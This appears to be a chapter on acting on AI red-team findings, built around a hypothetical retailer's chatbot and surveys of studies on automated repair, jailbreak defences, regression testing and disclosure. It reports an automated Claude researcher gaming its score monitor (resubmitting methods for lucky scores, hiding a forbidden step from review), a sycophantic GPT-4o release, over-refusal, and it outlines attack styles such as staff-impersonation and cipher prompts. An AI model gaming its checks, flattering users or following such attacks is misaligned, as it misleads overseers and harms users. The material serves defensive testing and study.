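A model can read all 60 of the retailer's attack prompts in minutes and propose dozens of repairs, so the testers no longer have to choose twelve transcripts to save an engineer's time. But the model needs a way to check whether each repair worked, and it can change only the parts of the system it has access to. It should also be hard to trick, because the transcripts for cause B contain instructions that made one model misbehave, and the model reading them could follow those instructions too.

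In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an agent that reduces safety failures in other models through further training, with little human help. A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models. The table gives the share of the safety gap that its best method closed for each:

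| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Satisfied a measure of the goal instead of the user's real aim | 96% |
| Deception | Stated something it had internally judged false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in data or tool results | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
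| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that the source it was given didn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The safety gap is the distance between the model's original score on a test and a perfect score of 1. The share closed is

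(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so one low result makes the total low. Closing 75% of the gap on one test and 12% on another gives a total of 30%, and a repair that does nothing on one test gets a total of zero. The best methods also worked on larger models and improved the score on a test that Claude had never seen.

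Claude received a briefing that defined the behaviour to repair, named the tests, gave the model's original score on each and set out the rules. It received no failing cases, and the briefing contained no test questions, responses or failure reasons. Five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, wrote a training method, ran it for about half an hour and got back a score for each test. They could also see one another's results.

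This is almost the opposite of the retailer's report, which has plenty of examples but no reliable score for a proposed repair. The study shows that a model can find useful repairs from scores alone if it can try about 150 repairs. It doesn't show whether giving the model failing cases would have helped.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general ability. Starting Claude from a human idea made no clear difference.

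The comparison favours Claude because it could revise its methods after each score, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. Claude's score is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy results. Anthropic's summary of the study reports 85% for deception, averaged over several runs, against 20% for the human researchers. But the 20% is the average of six proposals, and Claude's best method did only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison and suggest that people build the tests, models search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

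A monitor flagged 39 of Claude's 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, Claude had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some others used training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the reviewing software. None of these was among the methods that the researchers reported. A retailer that let a model repair its assistant would face the same risk, so the model shouldn't be able to see every test case or edit the judge.

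Chen and colleagues also note that their tests only approximate how a model behaves in use, and that they didn't check whether the repairs survive further training for other purposes. They measured general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a repair might have damaged something else. In the main experiments, those measurements might have missed a model that had begun to refuse harmless requests. The researchers did screen for over-refusal when they had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

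The method also requires a test that measures the failure. New or rare failures often have no such test, and the retailer's two parcel prompts are too few to serve as one. Chen and colleagues propose software that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, but they haven't built it.

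## Does repairing the reported examples repair the weakness behind them?

In an afternoon, the chatbot team could block all 36 staff claims by rejecting any message that contains a phrase from those prompts, such as "I work here" or "member of staff". The finding would look fixed, but the assistant would still treat customers as staff if they made the claim in other words. Someone who wrote "I'm on the Leeds team" could still get a refund promise.

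The database team's repair for E doesn't have this problem, because the identity check doesn't depend on how a stranger words his question. The engineers can confirm this by reading the code and sending a few requests to the tool.

Most repairs fall between these two. A new instruction, a trained filter or further training works only if a model treats unfamiliar prompts like the familiar ones, and the only way to find out how often it will is to test it.

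### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much protection a developer can get from a single example. Attackers had broken the best defences of the time within hours of their release, so the paper proposed that developers watch for new kinds of attack and block each one quickly, instead of trying to build a system that resists everything.

They used six attack strategies. Two disguise a harmful request, one in a cipher and the other inside unfinished code or text. The others lead up to the request over a conversation, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, tell the model to add a warning instead of refusing, or have another model rewrite the request until it works. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. Each had a guard, a separate model that blocks incoming messages it classifies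 as attacks.

For each strategy, the researchers gave the defence as little as one successful example. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of it, spread over many different harmful requests. Five defences used these imitations in different ways:

| Defence | How it works | Results on altered versions of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model writes patterns that match known attacks, and the system blocks any message that fits one | Much weaker than on the original kind |
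| Embedding classifier | A small program sorts messages by their embeddings | Much weaker |
| Guard with examples | The guard sees the five most similar known attacks beside each message | Less of a drop |
| Retrained guard | The guard gets further training on the attacks and on harmless messages | Less of a drop, and the best of the five |
| Added reminder | The system adds a sentence to the user's message, written to counter the attack | Sometimes better than on the original kind |

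After retraining on one example of each strategy, the guard cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. An altered cipher attack, for instance, used Morse code when the guard had seen only other codes. The text patterns, which are the closest thing here to the retailer's list of phrases, cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect than the guard did when the attacks changed.

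The imitations accounted for most of the improvement. Without them, attacks on the system with the retrained guard succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over original and altered versions. With all 1,000 imitations per strategy, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. In the run without imitations, the researchers repeated the original examples until the training set was just as large, so the improvement came from training on different attacks, not just from more training. The capability of the model writing the imitations mattered less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

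Some imitations went wrong. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but became a request for instructions on building a device that warns a community of an emergency. A guard trained to block that message could start blocking other harmless messages.

Peng and colleagues measured over-refusal on real messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. All five defences refused more of these messages than before, though the researchers consider the increase acceptable. The retrained guard had the smallest increase, partly because they had set its threshold to keep refusals at the old level. It had also trained on harmless messages from the same collection, which probably made its increase look smaller. The collection had been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so it may contain few harmless messages that look like attacks, which are the ones a guard is most likely to block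 by mistake.

These results cover six attack strategies, and the defence had already been given at least one example of each. The altered versions were variations on those six, and nobody tested a seventh. If every example in the retailer's report were a staff claim, software could write 1,000 variants of each and produce only more staff claims, with no attacks through the order notes.

The guard also does not change the model behind it, so an attack that gets past the guard works as well as before. Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm and the developer has time to react. It may not be enough where a single reply can do serious damage, as when the retailer's assistant gives someone's address to a stranger.

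### How far do repairs carry over?

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of the 100 harmful questions in a public benchmark once, at temperature zero, and it refused them all. They then had a model write about 1,000 related questions in ordinary language for each original, without telling it to look for attacks. For 89 of the 100 originals, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to at least one related question. Plain paraphrases were enough to get a harmful answer for 67 of the originals.

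The researchers suspect that GPT-4o was trained on the benchmark's questions. If so, its perfect score on the original questions is weak evidence of how well it handles the subject.

For 68 of the original questions, at least ten related questions got harmful answers, so an occasional false alarm from the judge can't explain most of these results. For GPT-4, the researchers counted a related question only if it got a harmful answer in at least three of four tries, and they still found one for 82 of the 100 originals. GPT-4o refused most of the related questions, though, and on average about 36 of every 1,000 worked.

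Further training on a set of attacks can almost eliminate the success of attacks in the same style but do much less against others. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, generated attack prompts from descriptions of people, such as engineers and pharmacists, whose questions might sound professional. They trained a small Llama model to refuse 2,000 of these prompts and mixed in 7,000 ordinary instructions to avoid making it too cautious. Attack success fell from 70.37% to 0.37% on other prompts in the same style. It fell only from 44.55% to 19.35% on ReNeLLM, the unfinished-code strategy from Peng and colleagues' experiment, and rose slightly, from 2.56% to 3.66%, on CodeChameleon, which hides requests in encrypted text and code.

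About one ReNeLLM attack in five still worked after this repair. A developer who tested it only on prompts in the original style would miss this, because almost none of those prompts got through.

More varied training attacks seem to help. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained six copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2B, each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different attack generator. One generator produced almost identical prompts. About 98% of them worked on Gemma, but none worked on nine of ten other models. Another generator was designed to produce varied prompts, and 85% of these worked on Gemma and between 23% and 77% worked on the other ten models.

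The copy trained on the varied prompts best resisted attacks from the other generators that had learned by trial and error. The other five copies stayed vulnerable to the varied prompts. But four of the six generators had produced mostly prompts that didn't work on Gemma before the repair, so their training sets were poor for reasons other than a lack of variety. The fairest comparison is between the near-identical prompts and the varied ones, since both of those sets had worked well.

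### Do more attacks make a better repair?

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the latest of these studies, automates the whole cycle of attack and repair. In each round, three attack programs find prompts that work on the current model. The software then trains the model on them in several ways and keeps the safest version that still follows instructions and answers harmless requests. That version becomes the target of the next round. The researchers applied this to four models, and each went through one to three successful rounds.

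The average attack success rate fell from about 33% to 1% on a test drawn from the same collection of requests as the training attacks. The researchers also used X-Teaming, which wasn't part of the training. In this attack, several models work together to adapt their approach over a conversation. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, which is a large improvement, but the attack still succeeded on almost a third of its goals.

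The number of attacks used in training poorly predicted how often the model failed afterward. An appendix describes one round of repair on Qwen3.6-27B. The software first trained three versions on equal numbers of attacks from three sources, then tested them on 50 prompts of another kind, H-CoT. One version failed on 16% of the prompts and the other two on 30%. The software then used the best source to expand the training set from 1,022 examples to 4,092, including harmless ones. The new version failed on 26%.

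Zheng and colleagues point out that the mixture of examples and the amount of training also changed, so the larger set may not have caused the worse result. The difference is also small, at eight failures on 50 prompts (16%) against thirteen (26%), and each figure comes from a single training run. A further stage of training, which used the same source of attacks but a different method, reduced the failures to two. The case therefore shows only that a fourfold increase in examples didn't guarantee a better repair, not that extra examples do harm.

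For the retailer, this suggests that a fifteenth staff claim probably adds less to a training set than a second attack in Welsh.

### Testing the repair on new cases

The retailer's report printed seven of the 60 successful prompts and put the other 53 in an attachment. To test the repairs properly, the testers can leave some of those 53 out and use them afterwards as withheld cases. They should take some from each cause, because a random selection would be mostly staff claims. They could withhold a third of the prompts for A, B and C (twelve, four and two) and one of the four for D.

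Near-copies should stay together, either all shown to the engineers or all held back for testing. If attack software made ten of the staff claims by changing a few words in one prompt, and the engineers saw five of them, the other five would be a weak test of the repair.

One or two withheld prompts aren't enough to test C or D, so the testers also need new variants. For A, they could write prompts in which the customer claims to be a delivery driver or an auditor from head office. If the chatbot team used a model to generate training examples, a different model or a person should write the test variants. Otherwise, the test may repeat the result in AutoRed, where the repaired model looked almost perfect on prompts in the same style as its training examples.

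Testers should check that each variant works on the old assistant before using it on the new one. If the retailer's variants worked as rarely as the related questions did on GPT-4o, a set of 30 would contain about one working attack. The new assistant would pass the other 29 no matter what the engineers had changed.

Suppose the testers compare two repairs for A: the list of blocked phrases and a filter that checks refund promises in the assistant's replies. They send every attack prompt 14 times and count it as successful if at least one reply contains an invalid refund promise. A person reads the replies that the judge flags and removes the false alarms, since a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 13 false alarms in the 420 attempts with fresh variants alone.

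| Test | Old assistant | Blocked phrases | Refund check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 prompts the engineers saw | 23 work | 0 work | 1 works |
| 12 withheld prompts | 11 work | 7 work | 0 work |
| 30 fresh variants | 29 work | 21 work | 2 work |
| 200 harmless messages | 3 refused | 11 refused | 5 refused |

The blocked phrases look slightly better on the prompts the engineers saw, but they stop fewer than half of the attacks the engineers didn't see. They also turn away customers who write something like "a member of staff told me to contact you".

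The harmless messages should include ordinary questions and messages that resemble the attacks, such as one from a real employee who wants to return a kettle within 30 days. The set needs to be fairly large. Zheng and colleagues' software rejects any version whose rate of fully answering harmless requests is more than three percentage points below the original model's. By default, it checks this on 50 requests, so a version passes with one extra refusal but fails with two.

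Developers should separately measure whether a model still answers harmless requests after training. In the final results, another training method, MAGIC, reduced the success rate of standard attacks on one model from 53.5% to 4.75%, but the share of 250 harmless requests that the model fully answered also fell, from 96% to 83.6%. The ReSI version resisted the attacks slightly better and fully answered 93.2% of the harmless requests.

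### How many reruns are enough?

Even if a failure has not been repaired, every rerun of its prompt may pass by luck. The chance of this follows the same formula as the chance of missing a rare cause in a random sample. If the prompt triggers the failure 20% of the time, the chance that five reruns all pass is 0.8^5, or 33%. Getting that chance below 5% takes at least 14 reruns.

Fourteen passes are good evidence that something has changed, but they don't show that the weakness is gone. If the repair only cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 5%, the prompt would still pass all 14 reruns 49% of the time. At a 5% rate, it takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

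Testing each question only once can miss many failures. Addepalli and colleagues found that Mixtral, a model from Mistral, gave a harmful answer to 11 of the 100 original questions when each was tried once at a temperature of zero, and to 50 when each was tried 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. The change in temperature may explain part of the increase.

The original failure rate can also be misleading. The report includes prompts because they worked at least once in five attempts, and some of them did so by luck. Suppose a prompt really works 5% of the time. It has a 23% chance of working at least once in five attempts, and if it does, its reported rate will be 20% or more. When someone reruns it, the rate will usually be lower, so a repair that did nothing can seem to have worked. This is why the testers also rerun the old assistant on the same prompts, so that luck in the first test can't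 make the new one look better.

Rerunning a prompt tests only that prompt, and other prompts for the same cause may still work. If none of 30 independent withheld cases works, the true success rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That limit is 22% for the twelve withheld staff claims and 53% for the four for B. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases. Sending six prompts five times each doesn't count as 30 independent cases, because a repair may happen to block all six wordings.

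### The cost of withholding cases

Withholding some cases makes for a better test but gives the engineers less to work from. This hardly matters for A, since 24 staff claims are about as informative as 36. It matters more for E, because the testers have only two prompts, the husband's question and the one that just gives an order number.

If the engineers saw only the first prompt, they might decide that the assistant is too trusting of relatives and add a rule about them. Testing with the withheld prompt would expose the mistake, but only after they had built the wrong repair, and strangers could still get customers' addresses in the meantime. If the engineers saw both prompts, they would probably notice that the attacker doesn't need to pretend and check the lookup tool straight away. For a rare and serious weakness, it makes more sense to show the engineers everything and test the repair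 with fresh prompts and direct requests to the tool.

Withheld cases also become less useful as they are used. When one exposes a faulty repair, the engineers usually need to see it, and then it is no longer withheld. The testers could reveal only whether a repair passed, but that also leaks information if the engineers can keep submitting new repairs. Suppose each of the twelve withheld staff claims has a 10% chance of getting past any repair the team tries. A single repair would have a 28% chance of passing all twelve tests. If the team tried five equally weak repairs, the chance that at least one passed would be 81%.

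Automated repair makes this more likely, because software can try many more versions than a person can. In ReSI, the success rate of H-CoT attacks fell from 72–100% to 0–18%, depending on the model. But ReSI cautions that these results aren't independent evidence, because it also used H-CoT prompts from the final test to choose between versions. The X-Teaming results don't have this problem.

The retailer could keep a small set of withheld prompts for one final test before release and use fresh variants for earlier trials. If the final test fails, the testers would hand over those prompts and prepare new ones.

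### Regression tests

After the repairs, all 60 prompts can become regression tests, including those the testers withheld. Rerunning them after a change takes 300 attempts, at five per prompt, which software can do overnight.

The retailer should also run them when it hasn't changed anything itself. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a new model version from the supplier, or an update to the documents an assistant searches, can change the assistant's behaviour without any visible change in the product's code. The retailer rents its model, so a supplier's update could bring back the refund failures in Welsh.

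The team can't expect a perfect score every time. If each prompt still has a 1% chance of causing a failure, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 attempts. For A to D, it makes more sense to compare the failure rate with that of the previous version and investigate a clear rise. For E, a single confirmed failure should stop the release, because the code should never return another customer's order.

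Old regression tests gradually become a worse measure of how safe the assistant is, because whenever one fails, the engineers adjust the assistant until it passes. After a year, the assistant may pass nearly all of them and still be open to attacks that use a different approach, much as GPT-4o refused every question in the benchmark but answered many related ones. The tests are still worth running, since a failure can show that an old weakness has returned. But the team should add new attack prompts after every round of testing and report their results separately. Otherwise, the overall pass rate will tend to rise simply because the old prompts outnumber the new ones.

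## Why do some reported failures go unrepaired?

Suppose three months after the report, the retailer's engineers have repaired four of the five weaknesses. The assistant still doesn't apply the refund rule in Welsh (cause D), and nobody has built the filter that would check its Welsh replies. Perhaps someone decided the filter wasn't worth the money, or everyone forgot about it. The retailer can't learn which from the regression tests, because the Welsh prompts fail either way.

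### Good reasons to leave a failure alone

Sometimes there is nothing to repair, because the judge misread a harmless response and a person has since corrected the verdict.

Other failures are real but do very little harm. If a tester gets the assistant to write a rude limerick about the retailer's kettles, the assistant has broken a rule about tone, but only the tester has seen the limerick. People may also disagree about whether such a reply is a failure. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on attacking AI models by the kind of risk they studied. They counted 69 on risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and only 19 on harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. They think developers have spent too much effort on the disputed kind, and they link this to over-refusal, such as a model refusing to explain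 how to buy a can of Coke.

A repair can also cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a retailer's assistant promises an invalid refund in three Welsh chats a month, worth £40 on average. The retailer honours the promises, so it loses £120 a month. If the translation filter would cost £900 a month to run, it makes sense for the retailer to do without it.

This comparison works because the retailer pays for both the harm and the repair. It would be a poor argument for leaving E unrepaired, because a leaked address harms the customer. The estimate also assumes that people will keep behaving as they do now. If someone posts the Welsh trick on a forum and 100 people use it in a month, the retailer will lose £4,000.

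Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) agree in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that organisations don't have to address every risk their testers find. But they want organisations to track the problems, rank them by risk, make repairs and check that the repairs cause no new problems. They write that testing without these steps is "merely a performative exercise". A company that accepts a risk can skip the repair, but it still has to track the problem.

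### Recording the decision

A record of the decision lets an engineer who joins next year find out why the weakness is still there. Feffer and colleagues suggest questions that could shape such a record. The organisers should ask before a test how much risk is acceptable, and afterwards how to measure whether a repair works and how to hold people accountable for it. Settling the acceptable level in advance helps because a manager who wants to launch may otherwise set it just above whatever the testers found.

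The retailer's record for D could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | D: the assistant doesn't apply the refund rule in Welsh. Four attack prompts, attached. |
| Decision | Accept the risk for now. |
| Reason | Expected loss of about £120 a month, against £900 for a translation filter. |
| Evidence | A Welsh speaker read all 300 Welsh chats from one month and found three invalid promises. |
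| Who bears the harm | The retailer, which honours the promises. |
| Alternatives considered | Translation filter (too expensive); no service in Welsh (turns customers away). |
| Protection in the meantime | A member of staff approves any refund over £100 that the assistant promises in Welsh. |
| Decided by | The head of customer service, who pays for refunds. |
| Objections | One tester expects the trick to spread. Her note is attached. |
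| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the losses pass £500 in a month or the supplier changes the model. |

Three invalid promises in one month is a small sample, so the long-run average could plausibly be as high as nine a month. Even nine would cost only £360, and the decision would still be sound. The name on the decision matters too, because the engineer who would have to build the filter would have an obvious reason to accept the risk if she could do so on her own.

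A false alarm needs only a line or two on who read the response and why it was acceptable. Without that note, the same case may appear in the next report and take up another engineer's time.

### Why programmers ignore warnings

Some weaknesses survive although nobody decided to keep them, because the report went to the wrong team or the engineer couldn't reproduce the failure.

The evidence on how this happens is better for ordinary programming. Static analysis tools examine a program's code without running it and warn about likely bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists six reasons why engineers ignore these warnings. The tool may be outside their normal routine, the warning may not lead to any clear action, or they may not trust it or understand it. The other two reasons are that the bug may never occur in practice,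 or that it may be too expensive or risky to fix, and only these two are good reasons to leave a real bug alone.

Google tried for years to get its engineers to use one of these tools, FindBugs. In 2006, it began running FindBugs every night on all of its code and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard, which was separate from their usual work and mixed old problems with new ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers joined a week-long review of the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, so at least 1,106 warnings led to a bug report but no fix. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the bugs were real but a significant share weren't important enough to fix, so a low repair rate doesn't prove that developers neglected the reports.

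Google had more success when it moved the checks earlier in development. For each new check, a team first fixed every existing instance of the bug. It then made the check an error that stops the program from being built, because engineers had ignored warnings. In a survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged at this stage to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the company's shared codebase. The difference is partly because testing and review have already removed many serious bugs from finished code, but engineers are also reluctant to change code that they have tested and released.

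The retailer's regression tests can work the same way if a confirmed leak blocks the release, because an engineer can't ignore a blocked release, whereas she can put off reading a quarterly report.

Google allows at most 10% "effective false positives" among the warnings it shows during code review. A warning counts as one if the developer takes no action on it, even if the bug is real and she just didn't understand the warning. One author chose the figure somewhat arbitrarily, though other companies use a similar limit. The retailer's unchecked list, with 38% false alarms, would have exceeded this limit even if every failure reason had been clear.

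Clear explanations seem to be rare. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them from one large company. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 19 had trouble understanding the results. One wanted to know why the tool flagged his code and what he should write instead, but nothing in the warning helped.

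The percentages from these studies probably don't carry over to AI testing. A failing case records something the target did, so it's harder to dismiss as theoretical than a bug predicted by a static analysis tool. But a static warning usually points to a line of code and sometimes includes a ready-made fix. A transcript of a bad refund promise does neither, so engineers may find it harder to act on.

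### Testing at the end of development

A clear report doesn't help if its recipients don't want the problem found. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems or do closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design can mean rebuilding the product and delaying its launch.

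One tester from an outside firm worked on weather-prediction software. His team got it to produce fake disaster warnings, which managers at first thought they could use to promote the product on social media. The team also got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. The defenders couldn't repair this because the flaw was in the system's architecture. The managers, who the tester said "want the blue team [the defenders] to win," were furious and ordered his team to stop the attacks.

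Another tester said his boss had hinted, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Testers may not have much power to resist. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. An engineer at an online shopping company said regulators were unlikely to single it out, so it aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry. A company with that aim has little reason to repair any but its most embarrassing failures.

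The weather team's managers don't seem to have misunderstood the problem, so a better list of fields wouldn't have helped much. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, while the design is still easy to change and the company has spent less on it. This recommendation fits Google's experience, but Ren and colleagues didn't test whether following it leads to more repairs.

These interviews show that such pressure exists but not how common it is. The researchers recruited participants through social media and then through those participants' contacts. The average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience of this work, and five were university researchers. Nearly all participants described events from the testers' side, and the weather company's managers might give a different account.

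Companies are hard to study through interviews. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of attack prompts. They invited 16 people who worked in industry, but only three agreed to take part.

### When good scores outweigh a tester's doubts

Testers' concerns can be outweighed even when nobody wants to silence them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

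Nobody had to attack the model to get these replies, so this wasn't a failure of adversarial testing. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had noticed before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

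The testers hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm caused by malicious users. The favourable user ratings were weak evidence, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI had also trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse.

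A different kind of report might have been more persuasive. Suppose a tester writes 40 messages in which someone describes a rash plan, such as quitting a job after one argument. She sends each message to the old and new versions, and a colleague labels the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If the new version endorses 22 of the plans and the old one endorses 9, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. She could attach a few pairs of replies, point out that OpenAI's own guidelines discourage sycophancy, and explain why user ratings might miss the problem.

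That would have given the decision-makers a number to compare with the others, though they might still have launched. It also skips the hardest step, working out what "slightly off" means. A tester with a vague worry needs time to do that before the launch, and someone must have the authority to give her that time.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user tests look good. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which is consistent with that promise. But internal tests had already shown that model's problems, so we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do if it had testers' impressions alone.

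### How often do developers repair what testers report?

All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in January 2024 found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers proposed or made repairs but often gave few details, and there was no standard for reporting how much the repairs helped. Outsiders therefore often couldn't tell whether the developers had done enough. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because of conflicts of interest, while outside testers who might recommend it usually can't enforce it.

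Developers have published more about individual repairs since then, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work with government testers don't include the share of reported failures that each company repaired.

A repair rate would also need a clear definition. Google's week of work on FindBugs warnings could be reported as a repair rate of 7% of all the warnings, 16% of those the engineers reviewed, or as much as 37% of those with a bug report. If the retailer had repaired only A, it could claim to have dealt with 36 of the 60 attack prompts, or 60%. But it would have repaired only one of its five weaknesses, and the order tool would still give out addresses.

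## Who should see the full attack and the full response?

Suppose one of the retailer's testers mistypes a test order number while checking the order lookup. The number belongs to a real customer, R. Ellis, and the assistant replies with her name, home address and parcel's due date. The engineers need the exact text to reproduce the failure. But the transcript contains Ellis's address, and until the database team adds the identity check, anyone who reads the attack prompt can use it to get more addresses.

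Other transcripts contain instructions for making a weapon, or abuse that upsets the people who have to read it. Ganguli and colleagues provided a short preview of each harmful conversation so their reviewers could skip it.

### Two separate risks

An attack prompt is risky if someone could reuse it on this target or another one. Repairing the target can reduce that risk, but it doesn't make the response any safer to share, because the response's risk comes from what it contains. Once the identity check is running, the Ellis prompt no longer works, but the response still contains her private address.

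Testers should judge separately whether the attack and the response are safe to share. Suppose a tester gets a rude limerick using a jailbreak that works on almost any request. The limerick is safe to share, but the prompt might get something much worse out of the same model. If a plain question gets accurate instructions for making a poison, the response is dangerous, but the prompt contains no trick that needs hiding.

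It can be hard to tell whether a response contains real personal data. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to get personal information from their models. Some of the addresses in the replies were invented, but the researchers couldn't easily check things like social security numbers. Before publishing the dataset, they searched it for text in the format of an address, phone number or identity number, and removed every match. They acknowledge that such a filter makes mistakes. The retailer can check addresses more reliably, because its log of tool calls shows whether an address came from the database.

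### Four levels of disclosure

The testers can describe the Ellis case at four levels of detail:

| Level | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Full text under access control | The whole conversation and the tool log, in a folder that only named people can open and that records each visit |
| Harmful detail removed | "My order number is [removed]. When will it arrive?" and "It's due on Thursday at [address], [name]." |
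| Description of the attack class | "Someone who isn't signed in can get the name and address on an order by giving its number." |
| Counts alone | "Two of the five attack prompts about other people's orders worked." |

Access control only works if the testers know where all the copies of the attack and response are. If another company runs the model judge, the retailer has already sent that company Ellis's address. The report's attachments and the regression tests may also contain copies.

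To protect Ellis, it's better to repeat the attack with an invented order than to remove the real order number, because the engineer can't send a prompt with the number missing. If the assistant reveals the invented address too, the testers can quote that conversation in full in the report, and the engineer can reproduce it without seeing anyone's real data.

A dangerous response is harder to replace. The testers can cut the dangerous steps and keep the opening lines, which show that the model complied. But someone with access to the full text has to check the verdict first, because readers of the shortened version can't tell whether the missing steps would have worked.

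A description can be as dangerous as the full text. The sentence in the table gives a thief everything he needs, because this attack involves no clever wording. A description such as "The attacker hides the request in a cipher" reveals less, because the reader would still have to find a cipher and a wording that work. Until the identity check is in place, the retailer should guard the one-sentence description as carefully as the prompt.

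### What each reader needs

The repair team needs the full attack prompt and the log of what the lookup returned, but the version with the invented order is enough. A manager who has to decide whether to switch off the lookup needs to know what a stranger could learn, how often the attack works and how long the repair will take. The redacted exchange would help her too, because it shows the harm more clearly than "two of five" does.

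The person responsible for data protection does need Ellis's name, because the retailer may have to tell her what happened. The retailer can delete the original transcript once nobody needs it.

Outside auditors and regulators need some complete cases to check the verdicts. They should choose the cases themselves or have them drawn at random, as the EU's code requires for its five samples, because a company that picks the cases can leave out the embarrassing ones.

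Another retailer that uses the same order tool needs the description and a prompt to try on its own system, but it doesn't need the response. The public mainly needs to know whether strangers could see customers' orders, for how long, and whether the retailer has fixed the problem.

Longpre and colleagues make a similar distinction in FLARE-AI, their form for reporting AI flaws. Developers get the full technical details, while public AI incident databases get only public information. The system doesn't store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

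### Evidence that is illegal to keep

Some material is illegal to possess even as evidence. Longpre and colleagues discuss sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. These offences can involve strict liability, meaning a person can be guilty without intending harm. A tester who saves such an image to prove that a model produced it, or attaches it to a report, may be breaking the law.

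Few reporting forms warn people about this. Of the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared, only the AI Incident Database is marked as giving guidance. Google's programme for security flaws sends people to a separate channel for illegal content.

Child-safety organisations recommended splitting the report in two. One report, with the detailed evidence, would go to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and follow that body's instructions. The other would leave out that evidence and identify the model and the kind of failure. Some experts wanted to remove the free-text boxes from this second report, because even a detailed description might count as distributing illegal content.

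FLARE-AI is stricter. If a reporter says the flaw involves such material, the form directs them to the authorities and doesn't accept the report. This keeps illegal images out of the system, but the developer then has to learn about the failure some other way.

### Do developers warn one another?

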